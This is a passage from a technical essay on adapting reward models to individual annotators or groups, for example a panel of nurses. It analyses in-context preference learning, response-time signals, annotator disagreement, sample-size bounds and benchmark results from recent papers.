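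The matrix U converts the average into weights. Training fits U to past people, and the model then applies the same U to everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that there is a single best U and that training with N demonstrations per person comes within a distance of order 1/N of it, so poor training can't explain the errors that remain.

With unlimited demonstrations from a new person, the average settles at

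μ(w) = average over comparisons of tanh(w · d / 2) × d.

The tanh term is the probability that the person picks the first answer minus the probability that they pick the second. It is 0.46 for a gap of 1, 0.91 for a gap of 3 and 0.995 for a gap of 6, so doubling a strong preference barely changes the average. To be right about everyone, the read-out would have to recover w from μ(w) for every possible w. The read-out is a matrix, so it is linear and can't invert the nonlinear function μ. The model therefore stays wrong about some people however many demonstrations they provide.

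The proof uses a case with a single feature, such as length, on which the two answers always differ by one unit. Past people's probabilities of choosing the longer answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The best read-out multiplies the average by about 2.6. (The published proof has a stray factor of one half, which doesn't affect its conclusion.) For a new person who picks the longer answer 99% of the time, the average is 0.98 and the predicted gap is 2.55, which corresponds to a 93% chance of picking the longer answer. For someone who picks it 60% of the time, the model predicts 63%.

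In this case the model always identifies the more likely choice and gets only its probability wrong. Held-out agreement therefore would not fall, although the distorted scores could still matter in RLHF. The theorem applies even to people within the training population, because one multiplier can't fit all of them.

### Binary labels do identify the person

The following check is not in the paper. Take two people with different weights, w and v. Since tanh always rises, the person with the larger gap on a comparison also has the larger tanh, so the product

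[tanh(w · d / 2) − tanh(v · d / 2)] × (w · d − v · d)

is never negative, and it is positive wherever their gaps differ. Such comparisons must occur unless some feature is redundant, meaning that it always moves in step with a combination of the others. Averaging the product over all comparisons therefore gives

(μ(w) − μ(v)) · (w − v) > 0,

so μ(w) and μ(v) can't be equal. (In the language of calculus, μ is the gradient of a strictly convex function.) Each person produces a different average, and unlimited labels are enough to work out who produced it.

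A single binary comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Sun and colleagues say this of binary comparisons in general, but it holds for repeated comparisons only if the person always makes the same choice. When choices vary according to the Bradley-Terry formula, how often a person picks each answer reveals the strength of the preference. Someone who picks an answer 95% of the time prefers it more strongly than someone who picks it 73% of the time.

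Logistic regression can use this information. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), a theoretical study that Sun and colleagues cite, notes the standard result that when choices follow the logistic formula, the true weights minimise the expected loss. With unlimited labels, logistic regression therefore finds w for anyone, including people unlike any of the earlier ones. Like the one-layer model, it uses the labels only through the average m, but it solves for the weights that would produce this average instead of multiplying it by a fixed matrix.

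Research on response times, which Sun and colleagues draw on, also treats binary labels as sufficient but inefficient. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that learning from choices alone often takes many queries. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the differences in value that models learn from binary choices often correlate with how quickly people chose, which suggests that the choices carry some information about preference strength.

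The fixed read-out also makes less efficient use of a limited number of labels. Suppose there is one feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a person gives it a weight of 6. With 100 labels, logistic regression estimates the weight with a standard error of about 1.4. A method that uses only the average would need about 2,000 labels for the same precision, even if it could invert the curve perfectly, because the average depends partly on which comparisons are on the list. Logistic regression corrects for this.

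### A new person who combines two familiar tastes

With two features, the read-out can also be wrong about which response an annotator is more likely to choose. Suppose the differences in length and caution are independent standard normal variables. Suppose also that half of the past annotators care only about length, with a weight of 1, and the other half care only about caution, with a weight of 6.

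For the first group, the length average settles at 0.413 and the caution average at 0. For the second, the length average settles at 0 and the caution average at 0.764. One read-out fits both groups perfectly. It multiplies the length average by 1 / 0.413 = 2.42 and the caution average by 6 / 0.764 = 7.85.

Consider a new annotator, a nurse who cares equally about length and caution. Her average has two equal parts, but the read-out multiplies the length part by 2.42 and the caution part by 7.85, so the model behaves as if she cared 3.2 times as much about caution. On a plot with length across and caution upwards, her true weights point at 45 degrees and the estimated weights at 72.9 degrees. With these features, two sets of weights lead to different choices on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The model therefore mispredicts her more likely choice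 on 27.9 / 180 = 15.5% of comparisons, and more demonstrations will not reduce this.

The loss in held-out agreement is smaller because many of those comparisons are close. If her weights are 2 and 2, a model using those weights would agree with 83% of her choices, and the read-out with 77%. Logistic regression on her labels would approach 83% as she supplied more of them.

The error arises because past people who cared about caution also had stronger preferences. If both groups had had equally strong preferences, the read-out would have multiplied both features by the same number and found the likelier choice for any new person. A company can reduce this kind of error by including earlier annotators with both strong and weak preferences on each feature. The example also shows that predictions can be wrong for a new person whose tastes are all familiar, since this nurse only combines two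 tastes already present in the training data.

### What response time adds

Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers. The larger the score gap, the faster the evidence drifts towards a threshold and the sooner the person decides. In suitable units, the average decision time is tanh(gap / 2) / (2 × gap), or 1/4 when the gap is zero. The average label is tanh(gap / 2), so the curved part cancels in the ratio:

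gap = ½ × average label / average time.

The one-layer model can now average (label / time) × d instead of label × d. Once corrected for how the features vary and correlate, this average is proportional to the weights w, and a single fixed read-out can recover w for every new person.

| Score gap | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Average decision time, compared with a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
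| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |

As the gap grows from 3 to 5, people's choices hardly change, but their decision time falls by about a third. For weak preferences, choices are more informative than response times. This fits *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which concludes that response times complement choices particularly when preferences are strong. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), the drift-diffusion model without response times reduces to the logit model, which logistic regression fits. Using response times therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but it is optional.

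The guarantee for response times also requires many people to judge each comparison, all with the same weights. If K people judge each one, the error bound contains a term of order 1/K that more demonstrations don't reduce. But when many like-minded people judge each comparison, their choices alone are enough to estimate the gap. For example, a 62–38 split for answer B means a gap of −0.5. The guarantee is weak when only a few people judge a comparison and all pick the same answer, which is when response times would be most useful.

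Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to measure or collect reliably. Logging them is fairly easy, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* points out that researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments not designed to study them. Interpreting them is harder. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) treats the measured time as a decision time plus a latency unrelated to preference. In its polls, crowdworkers answered faster and more randomly than students, and their response times tracked their preferences less closely.

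The nurses would spend most of the measured time reading. Four paragraphs take longer to read than two sentences, so response time would depend on length, one of the features the company is trying to learn about. *Preference Learning with Response Time* proposes a loss that keeps small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned rewards. But a nurse who stops to answer the phone, or reads only the first lines of a long answer, introduces a larger error.

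### Simulated people and food choices

Sun and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people. They drew the preference weights of the people used in training from two clusters and those of the unfamiliar people from a third, separate cluster. They compared the one-layer model with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

| Accuracy | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
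| One-layer model, labels only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| GPT-2, labels only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| One-layer model, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

With labels alone, both models did much worse on annotators with unfamiliar preferences. Sun and colleagues take this to confirm their theorem, but the theorem covers only the one-layer model. GPT-2 doesn't have to use a fixed linear read-out, yet it lost 23 points, compared with 15 for the one-layer model. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 learned to recognise the two training clusters and relied on them even when the demonstrations showed different preferences.

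Using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people by 18 points and lowered it on familiar ones by 2. The gain is large, but the response times were simulated with the exact formula that the method assumes. Several simulated annotators also judged each comparison, and the paper does not report how many, or whether the label-only models also received averaged labels. If those models didn't, some of the gain comes from the additional annotators.

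The paper doesn't report results for a fine-tuned model or a logistic regression trained on the new people's labels. Either would have shown how much a method that solves for the weights could learn without response times. The 23-point drop is good evidence that GPT-2 failed to adapt, but without either comparison it doesn't show that the labels were inadequate.

The second test used real choices from 42 people. Each answered 60 to 200 questions by choosing between two pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. Sun and colleagues grouped a small subset of participants as the new "type", trained GPT-2 on the others, and gave it 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations.

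| Accuracy by number of demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, familiar people | 60.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Labels only, new people | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| With response times, familiar people | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| With response times, new people | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

The benefit of response times for new people grew from 2.4 points with four demonstrations to 7.4 with sixteen. This is encouraging because the times came from people rather than from the assumed formula. But the subset had only 42 participants, and a different subset could easily move the figures by a few points.

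These people also differed much less from those seen in training than the simulated ones did. With labels alone, accuracy was only 2.5 to 5.4 points lower for new participants than for familiar ones. This is partly because every participant had rated the foods from −10 to 10 beforehand, and the model's features were these ratings, their squares and their products. Most of a person's taste was therefore in the input before the model was given any demonstrations, and choosing the pair with the higher total rating might have worked quite well. Sun and colleagues do not report accuracy without demonstrations. Nurses comparing health advice have not rated its components in advance, so this test is weak evidence of how well the method would adapt a reward model to them.

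### Whether deeper models escape the limit

In principle, a deeper transformer can adapt to preferences unlike those seen in training. *Transformers as Statisticians* proves that a transformer can carry out logistic regression on the examples in its input, for any regression weights up to a size fixed in advance. The required number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. With k features and n examples, the excess error is of order k/n, the usual rate for fitting the weights directly. This contradicts the claim that adaptation is impossible even for expressive transformers, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they have not yet extended their proof to more complex architectures. But the construction may need an enormous number of attention heads, and the theorem shows only that suitable transformer weights exist, not that training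 will find them.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, describe a simpler mechanism with one attention head per layer. Each layer holds an estimate ŵ of the person's weights and improves it with

ŵ ← ŵ + α × sum over demonstrations of (share × label × d),

where α is a step size. The softmax sets each demonstration's share in proportion to exp(−label × ŵ · d), so the model pays most attention to the choices that its current estimate explains worst. Suppose there are two demonstrations, and the estimate favours the nurse's choice by one point in the first and the rejected answer by one point in the second. Their shares are 12% and 88%.

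If the estimate starts at zero, all shares in the first layer are equal, and the update is the same average that Sun and colleagues' model computes. Their model in effect stops after this step, while a deeper model can keep correcting the result. Zhang and Cao also prove that training a single layer and applying it repeatedly can produce such a deeper model. Its error shrinks with more layers and demonstrations.

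Their guarantee depends on conditions the nurses would not meet. It assumes that the labels contain no noise, so the model recovers only the relative sizes of the weights, not their overall strength, although that is enough to find the more likely choice. More importantly, it assumes that the people in training have weights pointing in every direction. A company that trains only on crowdworkers and a few similar panels can't assume that its model will learn the same procedure.

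Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained GPT-2-style models to predict numbers from a weighted sum of ten features, using only weight vectors within a set angle of a central direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well inside the training range and worse outside it. Above that threshold, they did well in all directions, including ones absent from training. When the models predicted one of two labels instead of a number, the threshold was about 135 degrees. In the number-prediction task, the threshold was the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

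The rule from the nurse example converts these angles into rates of disagreement. Two people whose preferences are 135 degrees apart favour different answers on three-quarters of comparisons. The five Reddit TL;DR workers in an earlier section disagreed with their majority on 13% to 19% of comparisons, which corresponds to only 23 to 34 degrees. This comparison is loose because real text features are not as evenly distributed as the rule assumes, but it suggests that ordinary annotators vary far too little to teach a model a general procedure.

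Narrow training also helps with familiar tasks. With short lists of examples, Goddard and colleagues' specialised models predicted these tasks better than ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting such weights, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. This narrowing makes their predictions worse on unfamiliar tasks. A theoretically ideal learner for the training range would never produce an estimate outside it. Models trained on angles of 45 degrees or more did somewhat better than this ideal outside the range, so they can extrapolate a little.

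New combinations of familiar tastes may be easier to adapt to. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a GPT-2 model's error was negligible on new functions that combined those it had trained on, even when training had included no such combinations. But that model received numerical labels. In the worked example, which used binary labels, the nurse's taste also combined two familiar ones, and the one-layer model still misjudged it.

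Preferences that differ from those in training only in strength can also cause problems. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to continue simple curves from noise-free examples. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 when the coefficients stayed within the training range, 0.04 when the range doubled and 4.3 when it was five times as wide. Least squares stayed exact throughout, so a model running such a procedure internally would not have lost accuracy in this way.

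A final normalisation step that caps the model's output partly caused the collapse, but models trained without it also failed. A capped output would do less harm to a reward model's held-out agreement, since a score gap that is too small can still favour the right answer. Binary labels also stay at +1 or −1 however strong the preference is, whereas numerical labels grow beyond the range seen in training. The collapse may therefore be milder for preferences. Even so, Naim and colleagues advise caution about replacing retraining with in-context learning when the data have shifted.

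A company can check for this problem before it relies on demonstrations for the nurses. It can leave its most unusual earlier panel out of meta-training, then give some of that panel's labels to both the in-context model and a logistic regression on reward features. If the regression predicts the panel's other choices better, the labels contain information that the in-context model isn't using, and adding more demonstrations may not help. The company could then add simulated panels to the training data whose feature weights point in many more directions than real annotators' do. This would probably make the model a little worse at adapting to familiar kinds of people from only a few labels.

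## Populations whose members disagree

The comparisons of demonstrations and fine-tuning so far mostly concern one person or a group that shares one taste. When the members of a panel disagree, its majority choices may not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of a panel of nurses rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. No set of scores can reproduce it, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for every pair.

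A full circle may be rare, but demonstrations from different nurses will often contradict each other, so the developer has to decide what the model should predict from them.

### Three targets for one panel

Suppose a caller asks whether to wake a feverish child for the next dose of medicine. Answer A suggests letting the child sleep and lists warning signs. Answer B refers the caller to a doctor. Sixty percent of the nurses prefer A.

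If the target is the majority's choice, the model should pick A. This choice also matches 60% of the nurses' individual labels, and no other single verdict could match more.

If the target is the share of nurses who prefer each answer, the model should give A a probability of 60%, which is a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Held-out agreement ignores the size of the gap, so the company has to check the average loss, which is 0.67 for a model that predicts 60% and 1.23 for one that predicts 95%. If the model chose at random, with a 60% chance of choosing A, its agreement would fall to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, even though its shares were right.

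If the model is meant to predict each nurse's own choice, it also needs information about which nurse is choosing. How much that information helps depends on why the nurses disagree.

| Panel | Best agreement, nurse unknown | Best agreement, nurse known |
|---|---|---|
| Every nurse picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Half the nurses pick A 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 60 in 100 always pick A, the rest always B | 60% | 100% |

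If the company collected only one label from each nurse, the labels would look the same in all three panels, so it needs several labels per nurse to tell the panels apart.

Barreto and colleagues use a 51–49 split to argue for the individual target. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users dissatisfied every time, and alternating between the answers leaves everybody dissatisfied about half the time. That argument applies when each user can have a different answer. The advice line has one assistant for all its callers, so its reward model needs one score per answer, and the target must be either the majority or the share. The share is usually the better target for RLHF because it also reflects how close the vote was. A safety score or a length penalty can outweigh a gap of 0.41, but probably not a gap of 3.

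### More labels or more nurses

A company that can afford 1,000 labels could ask 1,000 nurses for one each or ten nurses for a hundred each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this choice. It limits how far a model's average loss on the collected labels can be from its true average loss over the whole population. With m people and n labels from each,

difference ≤ (1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (W/n + B) ) ], where g = log(2/δ).

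The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, so g is 3.69 for 95% confidence. The loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W, the within-person variance, measures how much the model's loss varies from one comparison to another for the same person, averaged over people. B, the between-person variance, measures how much people's average losses differ. Extra labels from the same people reduce only the effect of W, because n does not divide B. Reducing the effect of B requires more people.

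The table uses W = 0.04 and B = 0.01. The last column gives the ordinary 95% margin of error for the same average, 1.96 × √((W/n + B) / m).

| People | Labels from each | Bound | Ordinary margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.063 |

The bound is about 13 times larger for ten people than for 1,000, which exaggerates the effect of disagreement. Even with no variance, the bound for ten people would be 0.25, because its largest term depends only on the number of people. The ordinary margin is a more realistic, though still rough, guide for a sample this small, and it is about 4.5 times larger for ten people than for 1,000. The bound applies only to a single model fixed in advance. For a model chosen by training on the same labels, Barreto and colleagues prove a looser version that grows with the range of models training can choose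 from.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each person gives only one. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible, and recruiting another nurse costs more than asking one for another label. Collecting one label per person is also a poor design for predicting individual choices, because it provides no evidence of which preferences go together in the same person.

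The bound concerns measuring a model's loss, but the same reasoning applies to choosing demonstrations. Ten demonstrations from one nurse show only that nurse's preferences. Suppose 60% of the nurses always prefer the more detailed answer and 40% the shorter one. A nurse picked at random has a 40% chance of being in the minority, and if she is, nine more of her labels only make the model more confident that nurses in general prefer the shorter answer. With one demonstration from each of ten nurses, the minority outnumbers the majority in 17% of samples and ties with it in 20%. With thirty nurses, these figures fall to 10% and 8%.

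The prompt should state that each label came from a different nurse. Otherwise a judge may treat the list as the work of one inconsistent person, especially if its meta-training used only examples from individual annotators.

### Predicting the spread of opinion in a country

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could reproduce the spread of opinion in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The share of people holding each opinion came from real surveys, but GPT-3.5 turned the questions and answers into short dialogues. The models had to state an opinion and then write an answer that expressed it, so the study tested writing rather than scoring.

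Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) uses a loss with two parts. One pulls the model's probability for each opinion towards the share of the country's people who hold it. The other trains the model to prefer answers that fit a given opinion. As a result, supporters and opponents of a policy no longer push the same score in opposite directions.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual shares, which is 0 for a perfect match.

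| | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five examples in the prompt | 0.528 | 0.552 | 0.531 |
| Pythia-2.8B, five examples in the prompt | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to use examples | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.211 |
| Pythia, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Pythia, DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Pythia, GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

Examples in the prompts of unmodified models did very badly, partly because of the format. The models had to give each opinion as a code followed by a description, and the two matched only about 25% of the time for Pythia and 43% for GPT-4o. A model that uses the codes wrongly will get the shares wrong even if it represents the country's opinions accurately.

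Once trained to use examples, Pythia performed almost as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning in two of the three countries. But Yao and colleagues built a separate model for each country, so this result does not show that demonstrations alone can adapt a model to a new country.

### A competition on annotators who disagree

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition provides more recent evidence, with labels from real people. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks, which were to predict how each annotator labelled an item and to predict the share of annotators who gave each label. The annotators judged irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The tasks raise the same problem of predicting people who disagree, though the annotators were not choosing between two chat answers.

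The two systems with the best overall ranks both put annotators' earlier labels in the prompt. The winner, described by Sorensen and Choi in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also used fine-tuning. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on more than 40 other datasets, then on each competition dataset, always with one annotator's labels listed together. At test time the prompt held an average of 16 to 35 of the annotator's labels, depending on the dataset. The table shows how removing parts of the system changed its scores for predicting individual labels (lower is better).

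| | Irony, 506 annotators | Sarcasm, 872 annotators | Paraphrase, 4 annotators | Inference, 4 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one demonstration | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the dataset itself | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

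Demonstrations improved results on all four datasets, even after fine-tuning. On the paraphrase data, the prompt also identified each annotator, so the model could in principle have used what it learned about that person's habits in training. It still did much worse when the prompt included only one of that person's labels.

On irony and sarcasm, which had more than 25,000 training labels each, the model trained on the dataset and given one demonstration did slightly better than the model given a full list but not trained on the dataset, although the difference for sarcasm was not statistically significant. On the two small datasets, which had about 1,500 labels each, the model given the full list did better. This fits the expectation that demonstrations do best when labels are few. But Sorensen and Choi had trained the model to read long lists, so testing it with one demonstration probably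 understates how well a model fine-tuned without demonstrations could do.

The gains on irony were small. The system's error of 0.289 means it agreed with 71.1% of the annotators' labels, compared with 68.4% for always answering "not ironic". Without the additional training, the same Gemma model with its full list of demonstrations had an error of 0.336, or 66.4% agreement, which is worse than always answering "not ironic".

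Demonstrations mattered less for predicting the share of annotators who chose each label. On irony, the winning system's distance was 0.422, so its predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average. The PromotionGo team scored 0.428, a statistical tie, by fine-tuning several small multilingual models without any information about who the annotators were. A company that needs only the panel's shares may therefore not need to model individual nurses.

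The average error of 21 points partly reflects the small number of labels, about five per irony item. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, the share among five of them differs from 60% by 17 points on average, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors of about that size. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about judging models against so few labels. A company that wants to test predicted shares should ask many nurses to label the same comparisons, which is the opposite of the best design for training.

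Ignatev and colleagues, who came second, used unmodified language models with ten of each annotator's labels in the prompt, then averaged the individual predictions to estimate the shares. On sarcasm, GPT-4o's distance was 0.792. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned to predict the shares directly, had a distance of 0.797. On paraphrases, where RoBERTa had only 400 training items, GPT-4o did much better, at 1.12 against 1.56. But another team's fine-tuned model reached 0.983 on the same data, so the weakness was specific to the way Ignatev and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa.

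GPT-4o's distance on sarcasm was 0.84 when the demonstrations were similar items. Choosing demonstrations to match each annotator's usual mix of labels lowered the distance to 0.792 but hardly changed the model's errors on individual labels.

Ignatev and colleagues also found that the models often predicted unanimous agreement where annotators had split. In one example, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?" More than half the annotators called the reply ironic, though it looks like a plain question. A judge may similarly predict that every nurse would choose the answer it rates as most sensible.

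Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that all the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows how well demonstrations work for known annotators, but not whether they can adapt a model to a panel of new annotators.

### Naming the group or showing its choices

A company can also tell a judge that the annotators are nurses, which requires no labels, so demonstrations are worth collecting only if they improve on that description.

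Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared in-context demonstrations with fine-tuning for 22 groups in the US population, defined by traits such as region, education and party. The models predicted what share of each group gave each answer to a survey question. They received either the group's name alone or the name plus five similar questions with the group's actual shares. Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 3,229 other questions. The table shows how far the predictions were from the actual shares, so lower is better.

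| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group name only | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Group name and five examples | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned, group name only | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Predicting equal shares for every answer would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents would score about 0.031. The examples made every model worse on these questions, but on questions from a second survey organisation they improved two of the four models, by 0.002 and 0.012.

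This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. With the group's name alone, Suh and colleagues read the shares from the model's probabilities for each answer, but with examples the model had to write the shares out in a structured format. They suggest that this format may be partly to blame. By contrast, Ignatev and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which also compared a group description with and without examples of the group's real shares, as evidence that adding people's labels to a description improves predictions.

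Fine-tuning clearly worked better. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B improved almost as much for groups missing from its training data, such as people over 65, as for groups in it. But these groups overlapped with the training groups, as in the GPO survey tests, and nurses may differ from crowdworkers in ways no survey has covered.

Suh and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned model used the group's name by giving it the wrong one. Its predictions for an education group got worse the further the named group's level of education was from the true group's. The original model showed no such pattern. A company could run the same check on a judge by replacing "nurses" with "teachers" and seeing whether the predictions change.

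When the target was an individual, Sorensen and Choi found that demonstrations helped everywhere, while demographic details made a significant difference only on irony, and a small one. This makes sense if people in the same group differ a lot, because a group's name can then be a reasonable guide to its average but reveal very little about a particular member. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu and Collier's *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* found that variables such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variance in people's labels in most subjective tasks.

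### Minorities within the panel

A group name can also lead a model to rely on stereotypes. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* lists stereotyping and exaggerated polarisation among the known risks of asking a model to answer as a member of a group. A judge told that the annotators are nurses might predict that they all want maximum caution. Demonstrations from the panel can correct this, but only if they include the nurses who differ from the rest. If 10% of the panel are community nurses with different priorities, ten demonstrations from randomly chosen nurses will include none from this group 35% of the time.

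Fine-tuning on pooled labels can also favour the majority. Yao and colleagues found that DPO widened the score gap in favour of majority answers, while the gap for minority answers was negative and kept falling. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed much closer to the actual share of each answer, so changing the weights does not in itself remove minority preferences. Even a reward model that correctly learns a 60–40 split can lead to an assistant that always gives the majority answer, because RLHF and picking the best of several answers both favour the higher score.

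How well a model represents a population also depends on who supplied its training data. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests a model with separate adapters for demographic groups, trained on data from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. An adapter trained on that forum learns from the people who post there, who may not be typical of Germans.

Developers can reduce the bias towards the majority if they know which subgroup each label came from. In tests by Suh and colleagues, fine-tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the distance to the human limit for each of the 22 groups. They think the gains were similar across groups because each group supplied the same number of training examples. With fine-tuning, a company can collect extra labels from community nurses and give each less weight in the loss, so that the panel's overall shares stay correct. Demonstrations in a prompt have no such weights,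 so adding more from community nurses could make the judge overestimate how common their view is.

One way to address this is to run the judge separately for each subgroup and combine the results. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does this with small language models fine-tuned on text from different communities, weighting each community's predictions by its share of the population. A company could instead use demonstrations, with a separate prompt for each group. If 70% of the panel are hospital nurses and 30% are community nurses, and the judge predicts that 75% of the first group and 25% of the second prefer answer A, the estimate for the panel is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. This keeps the minority's view visible and avoids contradictory labels from the two groups in the same prompt.

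Averaging doesn't guarantee accurate shares, though. When Suh and colleagues tested *Modular Pluralism* on US groups, it named the wrong answer as the most popular 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for prompting with the group's name. But its distance from the real shares was 0.285, worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. A company therefore has to test whichever prediction it cares about, the most popular answer or the shares.

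An evaluation should also measure agreement separately for each subgroup. If 10% of the nurses work in the community, and a model agrees with 40% of their labels and 80% of the other nurses' labels, its overall agreement is still 76%. A one-point gain among the other nurses would offset a nine-point loss among the community nurses, leaving the overall figure unchanged.
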